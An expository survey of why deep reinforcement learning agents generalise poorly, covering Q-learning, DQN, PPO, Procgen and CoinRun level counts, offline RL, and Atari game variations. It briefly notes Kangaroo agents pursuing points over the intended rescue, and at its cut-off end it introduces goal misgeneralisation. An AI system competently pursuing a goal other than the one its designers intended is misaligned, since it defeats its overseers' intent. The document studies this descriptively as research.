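# Why deep reinforcement learning generalises poorly, and why theory predicts its performance badly

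## What does it mean for a reinforcement learning agent to generalise?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Deep reinforcement learning (deep RL) uses a neural network, a function with many adjustable numerical weights, to choose the actions. *A Research Agenda for Usability and Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Soemers, Samothrakis and colleagues, 2024) lists applications including flying stratospheric balloons, controlling the magnets of fusion reactors and fitting language models to human preferences. Deep RL has two persistent weaknesses. Agents often fail when their surroundings differ slightly from those they trained in, and mathematical theory poorly predicts when training will work at all. A very small game can illustrate most of the terms needed to state these problems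 exactly.

### A game with three squares

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) uses the example of a column of three squares with an exit at each end. The agent can move up or down. Leaving by the bottom exit earns a reward of 1, every other move earns nothing, and either exit ends the episode. The square the agent stands on is the state, and the move it makes is the action. The return is the sum of rewards over the episode, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. If γ is 0.9, leaving by the bottom exit on the first move gives a return of 1, on the second 0.9 and on the third 0.81.

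A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The value function V(s) predicts the return from state s under a given policy. The Q-function Q(s, a) predicts the return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy.

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP), which Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write as a tuple:

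$$M = (S, A, R, T, p)$$

S is the set of states and A the set of actions. R(s, a, s′) is the reward for a move, T(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and p gives the probability of each starting state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever came before. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The Q-values of that best policy, Q\*, satisfy the Bellman equation:

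$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

In words, the value of a move is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next move. Moving down is therefore worth 1 from the bottom square, 0.9 from the middle and 0.81 from the top. If γ were 1, both moves from the middle square would be worth 1, because an agent that goes up can still turn back and collect the same reward. The agent could then no longer use the Q-function to choose between them.

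An agent that does not know T or R can still learn these numbers by Q-learning. It keeps a table with one entry for each state and action, and after every move it shifts the relevant entry towards a target, which is the reward just received plus γ times the best entry for the next state. Murphy works through a run that starts from a table of zeros and replaces each entry outright with its target. In the first episode, only the entry for moving down from the bottom square changes, and it becomes 1. In the second, the entry for moving down from the middle square becomes 0.9, and in the third, the one for the top square becomes 0.81. The values therefore spread back from the exit one square per episode. Each target includes the table's own prediction for the next state, which is called bootstrapping, and methods that learn this way are called temporal-difference (TD) learning. The alternative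 is to wait until the episode ends and use the actual return, which is often much less efficient.

### From a table to a network

The table for this game has six entries. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) describes the Atari 2600, the games console that became deep RL's main testing ground, as having 128 bytes of working memory and a joystick with 18 possible actions. Those 1,024 bits can take about 10³⁰⁸ different settings, so no computer could store a table of them all, and no agent could visit more than a tiny fraction. With a table, the agent also learns nothing about one state from experience of another, however similar the two are. A neural network computes Q(s, a) from the picture on the screen, so adjusting it after one screen also changes its predictions for similar screens. The network in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*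 (2015) did this with about 1.5 million weights. Some generalisation is therefore built into deep RL, because without it the agent could not learn even one Atari game.

DQN, short for deep Q-network, comes from Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Its network takes the last four frames of the game, shrunk and in grey, and outputs one Q-value for each action. The agent usually plays the action with the highest value, but sometimes a random one: always at first, and one time in ten after the first million frames. It stores every transition (state, action, reward, next state) in a memory of the most recent million frames. At each step it draws a random batch of 32 old transitions and adjusts the weights θ to reduce the squared error

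$$\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2$$

where θ⁻ stands for an earlier copy of the weights, which stays fixed during the adjustment. Drawing at random breaks up the strong resemblance between consecutive frames. With the same architecture and settings throughout, DQN beat all earlier learning methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three.

PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, adjusts the policy directly. In the version introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), several copies of the agent play for a fixed number of steps. The algorithm then uses a value function, trained alongside the policy, to estimate each action's advantage, which is how much better things went than predicted. PPO goes over the same batch of experience several times, making actions with a positive advantage more probable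 and the others less so. Too large a change can wreck the policy, so PPO calculates the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one, and the training objective does not reward raising a good action's ratio above 1.2 or lowering a bad one's below 0.8. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that the untrained policy scores 0 and the best result 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without any limit. PPO also bootstraps, since its advantage estimates use the value function's prediction for whatever lies beyond the last step played.

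### Levels, contexts and the generalisation gap

Supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples, has a standard way to measure generalisation. Researchers set some examples aside, train the network on the rest, and compute its average error on the examples they set aside, which usually come from the same distribution as the training examples. The generalisation gap is this test error minus the training error.

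To do the same for an agent, one must hold out whole tasks, such as the levels of a game. The usual formal frame is the contextual MDP, and *Before We Adapt* (2026) still describes it as the basis of most work on the problem. Kirk and colleagues define it as

$$\mathcal{M} = (S', A, O, R, T, C, \phi, p(s'|c), p(c))$$

The new element is the context c, which the environment draws from the set C with probability p(c) at the start of an episode and keeps constant until the end. A full state pairs an underlying state s′, from the set S′, with c. Rewards, transitions and starting positions can depend on c. The function φ maps the full state to the observation, from the set O, that the agent receives. In a computer game, c may be the random seed a program uses to build the level. Kirk and colleagues suggest that in medicine it could be the patient. The observation does not have to reveal c. If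 limited training leaves an agent unsure which environment it is in, it faces a partially observed task called the "epistemic POMDP".

Let J(π; C) be the expected return of policy π, averaged over the levels in C. The generalisation gap is then

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = J(\pi; C_{\text{train}}) - J(\pi; C_{\text{test}})$$

The order is the reverse of the supervised one because agents maximise return, whereas classifiers minimise error. Zero-shot transfer is the agent's performance J(π; C_test) without further training on the test levels. The agent may still adapt within an episode if its network has memory.

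The three-square game shows that the gap measures how much reward a policy loses outside its training levels, but not how well it plays. Suppose a program builds many versions of the game, each with its own wall colour and a gold mark at the exit that gives the reward, which is equally likely to be the top or the bottom. The agent starts in the middle. In one out of eight draws of three training levels, the reward is at the bottom in all three. The policy "always go down" then earns 0.9 on each of them. Across all levels it earns 0.9 half the time and nothing otherwise, so its average is 0.45 and its gap is 0.45. "Go to the gold" would earn 0.9 on every level, but on the three training levels it does no better than "always go down". An agent that moves at random earns about 0.38 on every level, so its gap is exactly zero even though its average is lower than that of "always go down".

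An agent that plays badly on both training and test levels can therefore have a small gap. Kirk and colleagues recommend return on the test levels as the main measure, with the gap as a supplement. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, also wants every reported gap to be accompanied by the score of a random player. Keshari trained PPO agents on eight games from Procgen, a benchmark whose levels are generated by a program. In the game heist, the agents scored 2.88 on unseen levels, where random play scored 3.15. Longer training raised their return on the training levels to about twice the random score but left their return on unseen levels unchanged, so the gap grew even though the agents had become no worse at new levels. Scores also depend on how an agent picks its actions. In the game miner, the same networks scored 5.93 on unseen levels when they sampled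 moves from their policy's probabilities and 0.60 when they always took the most probable move. Random play scored 1.17.

### Four meanings of one word

The oldest meaning of "generalising" in reinforcement learning is acting well in new states of a single task. An agent that has learned Breakout will meet arrangements of ball and bricks that it has never seen, and must still move the paddle sensibly. The MDP is the same in training and testing. This kind of generalisation lets a network replace a lookup table, but an agent that achieves it can still fail completely on a second level.

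New levels from the same generator are a harder test, and the closest to the one used in supervised learning. The rules and general look stay the same while the layout changes. How hard the test is depends on the number of training levels. An agent trained on a small fixed set can memorise those levels, and it will then do poorly on new ones. Kirk and colleagues note that if the agent trains on everything the generator can produce except a few held-out seeds, the test shows little beyond whether it memorised its training levels.

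The third kind of test changes the rules or the appearance, so that the test levels no longer come from the training distribution. Kirk and colleagues sort these changes by the part of the MDP that varies: the starting states, the observations, the dynamics (the transition function T) or the reward. Of the 55 environments in their survey, 42 vary the states and 29 the observations, but only 20 vary the reward and 19 the dynamics. Much of this difference arises because recolouring a scene takes less work than building a simulator with adjustable physics. When the reward changes, the agent also usually needs some signal of what the new goal is.

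Test conditions also differ in how far they are from the training conditions. Suppose an agent trains on columns of three to ten squares in which every move succeeds, and on three-square columns in which up to a fifth of moves slip. If training skipped the seven-square length, a seven-square column without slipping requires interpolation. A five-square column where one move in twenty slips requires what Kirk and colleagues call combinatorial interpolation, because each value is familiar but the combination is new. A thirty-square column requires extrapolation. Results on one of these kinds of generalisation are weak evidence about the others, and a bare claim that a method "improves generalisation" doesn't identify which kind improved.

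Transfer to a different domain, say from Pong to chess, lies outside the contextual MDP because that model assumes a fixed set of actions. Soemers and colleagues point out that such transfer is also hard in practice, because engineers write each environment as a separate program and have no shared language for describing a new problem to the agent. In the early Atari work, DQN was a general learning algorithm in the sense that it used one architecture and one training procedure for every game, but a network trained for one game could not play another well, according to *Learning to Play* (2026).

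### Why agents trained and tested on the same game

That distinction goes back to the purpose of the Atari benchmark. Bellemare and colleagues knew the rule against training and evaluating on the same data, and they applied it to whole games. They tuned their methods on five games and tested them on fifty others. Within each game, the agent started from scratch, learned for 5,000 episodes and was scored on 500 more episodes of the same game. The held-out games therefore tested whether an algorithm and its settings would carry over to new games, but not whether a trained agent would. This was a sensible design for researchers who wanted, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* puts it, a single algorithm that learns "each of the games separately".

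A much earlier survey, also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, noted that agents are often evaluated while they learn. An agent that keeps learning in the only environment it will ever face has no obvious need for a test set. Physical systems add a difficulty, because an engineer who wants to control one particular plant seldom has others to practise on. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found no established counterpart to cross-validation, the supervised learning practice of testing on successive held-out portions of the data.

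Testing agents on the levels they trained on hides any failure to generalise, because the gap between training and test performance is then zero by definition. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) suspected that deep RL made so little use of regularisation, the standard techniques for discouraging memorisation, because these techniques bring no visible benefit on a benchmark without a gap. They wrote that agents that have mastered ten levels of a video game "often fail catastrophically when first encountering the eleventh". Their game, CoinRun, used separate levels for training and testing.

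The first question is why a network that plays so well in one setting does so poorly in similar ones. The second is why theory predicts so little about when deep RL will succeed and how much experience it will need. Q-learning with a table provably reaches Q\* if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the size of its adjustments shrinks at a suitable rate. That proof does not carry over to a neural network. Mnih and colleagues knew of earlier results in which Q-learning with a neural network diverged, yet the combination worked on their games. Four years later, Schulman and colleagues still wrote that Q-learning with function approximation "fails on many simple problems" and "is poorly understood". A guarantee on unseen levels looks even harder to obtain. Kirk and colleagues think it almost certainly impossible to prove one from the structure of the contextual MDP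 alone.

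## How well do agents handle new levels of a game they have learned?

Without such a guarantee, researchers have to measure how agents do on unseen levels. Agents trained on tens or hundreds of levels score much lower on unseen ones, even when the same generator produced both. The gap usually disappears only after training on thousands of levels, or tens of thousands in some games.

### Memorising mazes

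Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built small grid mazes where an agent collects objects with positive rewards and avoids objects with negative ones. The highest possible total was 2.1 in every maze. They trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes with A3C, an algorithm that, like PPO, uses a value function to help adjust a policy. On the simplest kind of maze, the best agents scored 2.1 on their training mazes however many there were, so the agents couldn't be told apart by their training scores. On new mazes they scored −0.1 after training on 10 mazes, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000.

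In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues measured how much an agent can memorise. They flipped the sign of each object's reward in the training mazes with probability one half, and kept the flips fixed for each level. An object's appearance therefore no longer indicated whether it was worth collecting, and an agent could do well only by remembering individual levels. Agents still scored 2.1 on 100 such mazes, 2.0 on 1,000 and 1.2 on 10,000, while an untrained agent's expected score was negative. On new mazes with normal rewards, the trained agents scored between −0.6 and −0.1.

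The same network can therefore either memorise or generalise, and its size alone doesn't determine which. Its design also matters. The agents above used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in the picture. After training on 1,000 ordinary mazes, agents with fully connected networks, which have no such repetition, scored 1.6 on new levels, compared with 2.0 for those with convolutional networks. Larger convolutional networks memorised the random mazes about as well as the fully connected ones, or better, and still did better on new ordinary mazes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reusing filters suits a game in which an object is worth the same wherever it is.

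The maze study also showed that a common check for memorisation can miss overfitting. Atari games are deterministic, and a search program called Brute, which finds good sequences of actions without looking at the screen, had beaten the best learning method on 45 of 55 games. To catch this kind of memorisation, researchers added randomness to the tests. With "sticky actions", for example, the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. This exposes Brute, but Zhang and colleagues found that overfitted neural networks kept their high scores on the training mazes under sticky actions, random starting positions or both. An agent that has memorised a maze can still recover from a small detour. The overfitting showed up only when the agents were tested on separate levels.

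### How many levels CoinRun takes

Cobbe and colleagues made the same measurement on a larger scale with the platform game CoinRun. The character starts at the far left of a level and the only coin is at the far right, which matters when experimenters move the coin. Touching an obstacle is fatal, and the only reward is for the coin. They trained nine PPO agents for 256 million steps each. Eight had fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and the ninth had an unlimited supply, of which it met about two million. They ran the experiment five times, with fresh training sets, for each of two networks, the three-layer convolutional network familiar from Atari work and a deeper one called IMPALA-CNN. The table gives the average percentage of levels that the agents solved.

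| Training levels | Three-layer network, training levels | Three-layer network, new levels | IMPALA-CNN, training levels | IMPALA-CNN, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 12,000 | 89.1 | 86.4 | 98.1 | 97.5 |
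| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

An agent trained on 100 levels solved nearly all of them but failed a third of the new ones. Cobbe and colleagues call the three-layer network's overfitting substantial below 4,000 training levels, but even at 4,000 its success rate was 12 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels. At 16,000, its success rate on new levels was still 2.5 points below that of the agent trained on unlimited levels.

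Only part of this narrowing comes from better play on new levels. Between 500 and 8,000 training levels, the three-layer network's gap fell by 22 points, 13 from better play on new levels and 9 from worse play on the training levels, which had become too many for the network to master. The deeper network hardly had this problem, and it scored over 95% on new levels after training on 4,000. A better network reduced the number of levels an agent needed, as did standard regularisation in tests with 500 levels. But 100 training levels were too few for either network, and the deeper one did no better there than the three-layer one.

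The number of training levels an agent needs depends on the game, and a game that looks simple may need more. In RandomMazes, also from Cobbe and colleagues, the agent must find the exit of a maze up to 25 cells wide. It sees only the nine-by-nine patch of cells around it, but its network has a memory for what it has already seen. Agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those mazes and 68% of new ones. With 16,000 training mazes, they solved 99% of those and 87% of new ones, and the gap closed only at 128,000.

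### Training scores that rise with more levels

In supervised learning, a larger training set usually lowers the score on that set, because there is more to fit. The three-layer network in CoinRun followed this pattern at first. In a harder variant, CoinRun-Platforms, the training score also fell at first as levels were added, but then rose above its starting point. The levels of this variant are larger, with several coins scattered over platforms and monsters to avoid. Each coin is worth 1 point, and collecting all of them adds 9. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents for two billion steps and repeated each run three times. With 100 levels, the agents scored 14.0 in training and 2.2 on new levels. With 1,600 levels, they scored 10.4 in training and 8.9 on new levels. Both scores then rose together, reaching 15.2 with 409,600 levels and about 16 with an unlimited supply.

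Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum. A large random collection contains easy levels as well as hard ones, and an agent can learn skills on the easy levels that help it with the rest, so it generalises between training levels as well as to new ones. But these agents were still improving when training stopped. With unlimited levels, the score took some six billion steps to settle at about 20. The experiment shows that agents learn faster from many levels within a fixed amount of training, but not how well an agent with few levels would play if it trained for longer.

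### Procgen

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to the 16 games of Procgen, which include CoinRun. In maze, a mouse looks for cheese. In heist, the player needs coloured keys to reach a gem behind locked doors. Starpilot is a scrolling shooting game. Every game shows a 64 by 64 pixel colour image and accepts the same 15 actions, so one training program can run them all. The generator varies each level's layout and graphics, and where and when objects appear.

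The original protocol's "hard" setting trains PPO on 500 levels for 200 million steps and tests it on the full range of levels. The "easy" setting uses 200 levels and 25 million steps, and takes about 3 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 24 for the hard setting. The 200-level training set has become the usual choice. Recent work still uses it, for example *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025), a paper on agents that learn from a model of the game.

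To make scores from different games comparable, Cobbe and colleagues rescale each return R:

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

R_min is the score of an agent trained without seeing the screen, and R_max is roughly the best achievable score. The result is close to 0 for an agent that has learned nothing from the screen and close to 1 for one that plays almost perfectly.

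They then trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels at the hard setting. In almost every game the agents strongly overfitted small sets, and closing the gap between training and new levels took as many as 10,000 levels. Scores on new levels begin to climb at around 500 levels, the size of the standard training set. The generalisation gap measured on Procgen therefore depends on the number of training levels, and the same algorithm would usually show a larger gap with fewer than 500 and little or none with 10,000. Beyond a certain size, more levels again raised the training score in many games. In an extreme test that supports the curriculum explanation, Cobbe and colleagues picked, for each of eight games, a single hard level where random play almost never finds a reward. PPO trained on that level alone scored zero after 200 million steps.

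In another experiment, Cobbe and colleagues imitated Atari, where the agent meets the same screens in the same order every time. Agents played a fixed sequence of levels, moving on to the next level after each success and starting again from the first after a failure. In most games they became competent at the first several levels. Tests on random levels showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. An agent with a good Atari score could have the same weakness.

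Procgen remains difficult for agents that get little training. In 2026 experiments, Keshari trained PPO on 200 easy levels for 8 million steps, about a third of the recommended number, without the usual rescaling of rewards. On Procgen's scale, average scores on new levels were 0.72 in fruitbot, 0.39 in miner, 0.26 in starpilot and 0.14 in coinrun, and below 0.1 in bigfish, bossfight, dodgeball and heist. Low scores like these reflect both unfinished learning and poor generalisation, though in heist, at least, longer training did not help on new levels.

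### Learning from recorded play

All these agents could play their training levels any number of times. In medicine or driving, trial and error may be too dangerous or too expensive. Offline reinforcement learning instead trains an agent on a fixed recording of someone else's actions and their results. Until recently, researchers mostly tested such agents in the environment where the recording was made.

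Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024), in *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well agents trained on recorded play handle new levels. They trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game, recorded a million transitions of the trained agents' play, and gave the recordings to six learning methods. The simplest, behavioural cloning, uses supervised learning to predict the PPO agent's action from the screen and ignores rewards. Three offline RL methods, BCQ, CQL and IQL, learn a Q-function from the recorded rewards and limit their reliance on value estimates for actions that the recordings don't contain. The last two use transformers, networks that choose the next action based on a sequence of past observations and actions.

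Averaged over the 16 games, none of the six methods did as well as PPO on new levels. Behavioural cloning came closest, and it scored highest of the six on new levels in 12 games, sometimes by a very small margin. CQL or IQL scored highest in the other four (bigfish, bossfight, fruitbot and starpilot), none of which requires the player to find a way through a maze or across platforms. In starpilot, IQL scored 22.9 on new levels and cloning 17.7. The differences were largest in miner, where the player digs for diamonds under falling boulders. Cloning scored 12.4 on the training levels and 7.9 on new ones, while a transformer trained to imitate the same expert scored 11.1 on the training levels but only 1.5 on new ones.

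The success of cloning was unexpected because offline RL should, in theory, learn better from recordings that contain mediocre play. It can use rewards to work out which actions were good, whereas cloning copies the mistakes too. Mediratta and colleagues confirmed this advantage on single levels, where offline RL matched or beat cloning in most games when half the recording came from a half-trained agent. But when the same mixture was recorded on 200 levels, cloning did better on average.

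Much of the difference between the methods was already present on the training levels. On the mixed recordings, the methods had similar generalisation gaps on average, and cloning did better on new levels because it had learned the training levels better. In the platform game climber, with expert recordings, cloning scored 8.3 on the training levels, while the three offline RL methods scored between 1.9 and 5.2. The offline RL methods' poor scores on new levels are therefore partly a failure to learn from varied data. Cloning also had the highest average score in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find and buy a product that matches a written description. All the methods' scores on new WebShop descriptions began to fall if they trained for too long.

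Recording ten million transitions of expert play on the same 200 levels, instead of one million, raised scores only slightly on both those levels and new ones, and left the gap about the same. Spreading one million transitions over more levels, up to 100,000, improved play on new levels for every method. This agrees with the results for agents that play for themselves, but Mediratta and colleagues trained a new expert on each set of levels before recording it. An expert trained on 100,000 levels probably plays in a more general way than one trained on 200, and its actions may be better to copy. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the expert rather than from the number of levels recorded.

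Pessimism may be one reason offline RL is weak. Most methods deliberately underestimate the value of actions missing from the recording, and many researchers have tried to make this pessimism milder. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, argue that how the pessimism varies between situations matters more than how strong it is. Their example is a simulated arm whose shoulder may sit anywhere on a circle around the target. The right movement is the same at every position, apart from the rotation. Suppose an agent trains on four positions and the recording covers some of them better than others. Pessimism then leads it to value equivalent situations differently, and the network learns a distinction that fails everywhere else on the circle.

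Weltevrede and colleagues prove two results for an idealised, infinitely wide network trained to reproduce a given set of pessimistic values. Both assume that the values rank the best action first in every training situation. First, if the values respect the symmetry and the best action's value exceeds the others by a large enough margin, the agent is very likely to play optimally on new levels, however strong the pessimism. Second, in some tasks, even much milder pessimism guarantees worse than optimal play if it breaks the symmetry. Ordinary networks showed the same pattern on the simulated arm. The proofs take the values as given and don't cover learning them from a recording, and few tasks have a symmetry this exact. Whether the argument explains the Procgen results is still open.

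The choice of expert can also matter. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) compares agents trained to copy different experts on 200 levels each of maze and heist, which it describes as the hardest Procgen games to generalise in. As training went on, scores on new levels fell slightly for agents that copied ordinary experts, but kept rising for agents that copied experts who had part of the information about the task hidden from them. A plausible reason is that an expert who sees the whole maze walks straight to the goal, so the agent learns particular routes, while an expert who can't see the way has to search for it, so the agent learns to search, which is useful in any maze.

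## What happens when the game itself is changed?

New Procgen levels keep the rules, the objects and the general look of the levels an agent trained on. Researchers have also changed these things after training, for instance by recolouring a character, stopping the traffic or moving the goal. Scores often collapse, even when the change makes the game easier for people. These low scores are hard to interpret, because the agent may no longer play competently or may be competently doing the wrong thing.

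### Alternative modes of Atari games

Many Atari 2600 games came with extra modes to give human players variety. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) trained DQN on the default mode of four games for 50 million frames, then tested it in other modes without further training. In Freeway, one of the four games, the player earns a point each time they guide a chicken across a busy road. DQN scored 31.4 in the default mode but 15.8 in a mode with identical graphics where some cars speed up and slow down. A network trained from scratch in that mode scored 29.9.

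In another mode, which adds buses and has heavier, faster traffic, the DQN agent scored 0.2, while repeating the single best action throughout scores 5.0. The agent's score in this mode rose early in training, then fell as it trained further on the default mode, which is the usual sign of overfitting. The mode is also harder in itself, since a network trained in it from scratch reached only 4.8.

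### Games made easier

People also do worse when a game gets harder, so a lower score on a harder game is weak evidence of a fault specific to the agent. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues therefore looked mainly for changes that make a game easier for people, or at least no harder (*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, 2025). The games' source code is proprietary, so they altered the console's memory while a game was running.

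For example, in Pong, a form of table tennis against a built-in opponent, they found the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever its value shows that the ball is moving towards the agent, their program overwrites the opponent's vertical position with the previous one, so the opponent stands still after hitting the ball until the agent returns it. Their collection, HackAtari, contains more than 224 variations of more than 33 games.

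Blüml and colleagues tested six kinds of agent that play from the screen: DQN, three later variants of it (C51, i-DQN and MDQN), PPO, and IMPALA, which gathers experience on many machines at once and gave the IMPALA-CNN network its name. Each agent had trained only on the original game, for 200 million frames. The tests covered 32 variations of 17 games, with 30 episodes per variation. Every algorithm did markedly worse overall on the variations, although IMPALA's average stayed above that of expert human players.

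Games score on very different scales, so the comparison uses a relative measure of performance change:

$$PC = \frac{(M_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{new}}) - (M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}})}{|M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}}|}$$

M is the player's score and R is the score of random play, each in the changed (new) or original (old) game. A value of 0 means no change, and −1 means the player has dropped to the level of random play. In Pong, where the score is points won minus points lost, DQN's score fell from 19 to −15. Random play scores about −20.6 in both versions, so the change is −86%.

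Blüml and colleagues also tested human players on one variation of each of 15 of the games. The table shows scores before and after the change for eight of these games.

| Game and change | People | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after its shot | −15 → −12 | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 18 → 36 | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
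| Frostbite: ice floes lined up and still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Boxing: player coloured red | −3 → −1 | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball coloured red | 8 → 10 | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 238 → 287 | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

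IMPALA lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games, and the other algorithms did worse. In nine of the ten, the drop is clear from IMPALA's raw scores. The tenth appears to be Bowling with only the top two pins in play, where IMPALA's score rose from 45 to 62 but random play scored 90. It is unclear why IMPALA held up better than the others. Blüml and colleagues credit its training method in one place and differences in architecture in another, but their appendix describes the PPO agents as having an IMPALA-style network too.

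### What the human players show

Blüml and colleagues ran a human study to check that the variations are no harder than the original games. They recruited players online and gave each one a single game. Players practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for a score for another 15, and then played the variation for 15. The analysis kept 128 of the 160 people who completed the study (the paper's results section also mentions 134), excluding those who had stopped playing or had technical trouble. People did better on the variation than on the original in 13 of the 15 games, and in 11 of those by a wide margin. They did slightly worse on Bank Heist, where the change adds police cars that chase the player, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man's new maze.

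So most of the variations seem no harder for people. The study is less reliable as a comparison between people and agents. Everyone played the original first, so some of the improvement may come from practice. People also had instructions explaining the aim of the game and how to score, and the sample page for Freeway even included the change, that all cars are stopped. The agents had no such help, but they had far more practice. Their 200 million frames amount to over 900 hours of play at the console's 60 frames per second.

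The players were also beginners, and only eight or nine played each game. Their 55% gain in Pong looks large because they had originally scored only about five points more than random play, and they still lost heavily. In Breakout, IMPALA's score fell by three quarters but was still far higher than theirs.

Some variations also remove what the agent had learned to score points from. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs towards her joey and can score on the way by collecting fruit and punching monkeys. According to Blüml and colleagues, the agents prioritise fighting over the rescue. When the monkeys were removed, PPO's score fell from 13,525 to 0. The agent failed to do what a human designer would want, but its behaviour was consistent with its reward, because the original game gave many points for punching.

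Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) warn in *JAXtari* that a modification may change the objective or the best policy, in which case a drop in score is ambiguous. They rebuilt more than 45 Atari games in editable code, which lets experimenters change features that memory edits cannot, such as the position of Kangaroo's ladders. PPO agents trained on 15 of the rebuilt games performed worse on most modifications. On several games, their performance collapsed when only the graphics changed.

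### Shortcuts

The way the built-in opponent moves explains the Pong result. It moves down if the ball is below its paddle and up if the ball is above, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that agents use the opponent's paddle to judge where the ball is, and that they play worse if the opponent is hidden or behaves differently. If the opponent freezes while the ball approaches the agent, its paddle no longer tracks the ball when the agent most needs to know the ball's position.

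Researchers call this shortcut learning. A model relies on a feature that correlates with success in training, and fails when that correlation no longer holds. Shortcuts are hard to detect. One common diagnostic marks the parts of the screen that most influence the agent's choice. In Pong it highlights the ball and both paddles, as one would expect if the agent followed the ball, so only changing the game reveals whether the agent relies on a shortcut.

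Agents can also use colour as a shortcut. In Boxing, the DQN, PPO and IMPALA agents all scored above 90 in the original game but slightly below zero when their own boxer was turned red. One remedy is to replace the raw screen with a list of objects or a picture that marks only where the objects are. A PPO agent given such a picture scored 96 in Boxing before and after the colour change. But this did not prevent failure when the gameplay changed. When the enemies were removed from Kangaroo, the same kind of agent's score fell from 8,425 to 0.

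The most robust of these object-based agents were SCoBots, which choose actions with a decision tree, a series of simple tests on the objects' properties. Their performance fell by less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. Blüml and colleagues conclude that seeing the game as objects helps but is not enough by itself.

Part of the remaining weakness may come from how the list gives positions. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such lists normally use fixed screen coordinates. In the game Asterix, a cauldron five pixels to the player's right then looks different to the network at every height on the screen, and the agent has to learn the same response again for each one. They subtracted the player's position from that of every object:

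$$\Delta p_i = p_i - p_{\text{player}}$$

Derstroff and colleagues compared agents that were given screen coordinates with agents that were given relative positions and velocities. If the whole scene shifts, the relative values stay the same, so the policy must stay the same too. They trained the agents on the original games and tested them on HackAtari variations of 10 games. With screen coordinates, a simple network lost 62% of its performance and a transformer lost 30%. With relative coordinates, the losses were 7% and 4%.

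PPO playing from raw pixels also lost only 7% in this test, although its performance collapsed in the earlier study. The two studies used different games and measured loss differently, so neither result can be generalised to all changed games. The same pixel agents lost 88% when Derstroff and colleagues merely shifted the picture by trimming its empty border.

Relative coordinates work because a person has told the agent that distances from the player matter and positions on the screen do not. A person also has to choose the reference object. In Tag, a simple chasing game, a transformer agent made 22.4 catches per episode when positions were measured from the player, and 0.7 when they were measured from an irrelevant moving object. The Atari agents also received exact object positions from the console's memory, which a robot with a camera would not have.

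### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent that misjudges where the ball is has lost some of its competence. A shortcut can also change what the agent pursues, and may leave its skills intact. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) using CoinRun, where the coin always sits at the right-hand end of the level. They trained PPO agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, then put the coin in random places.

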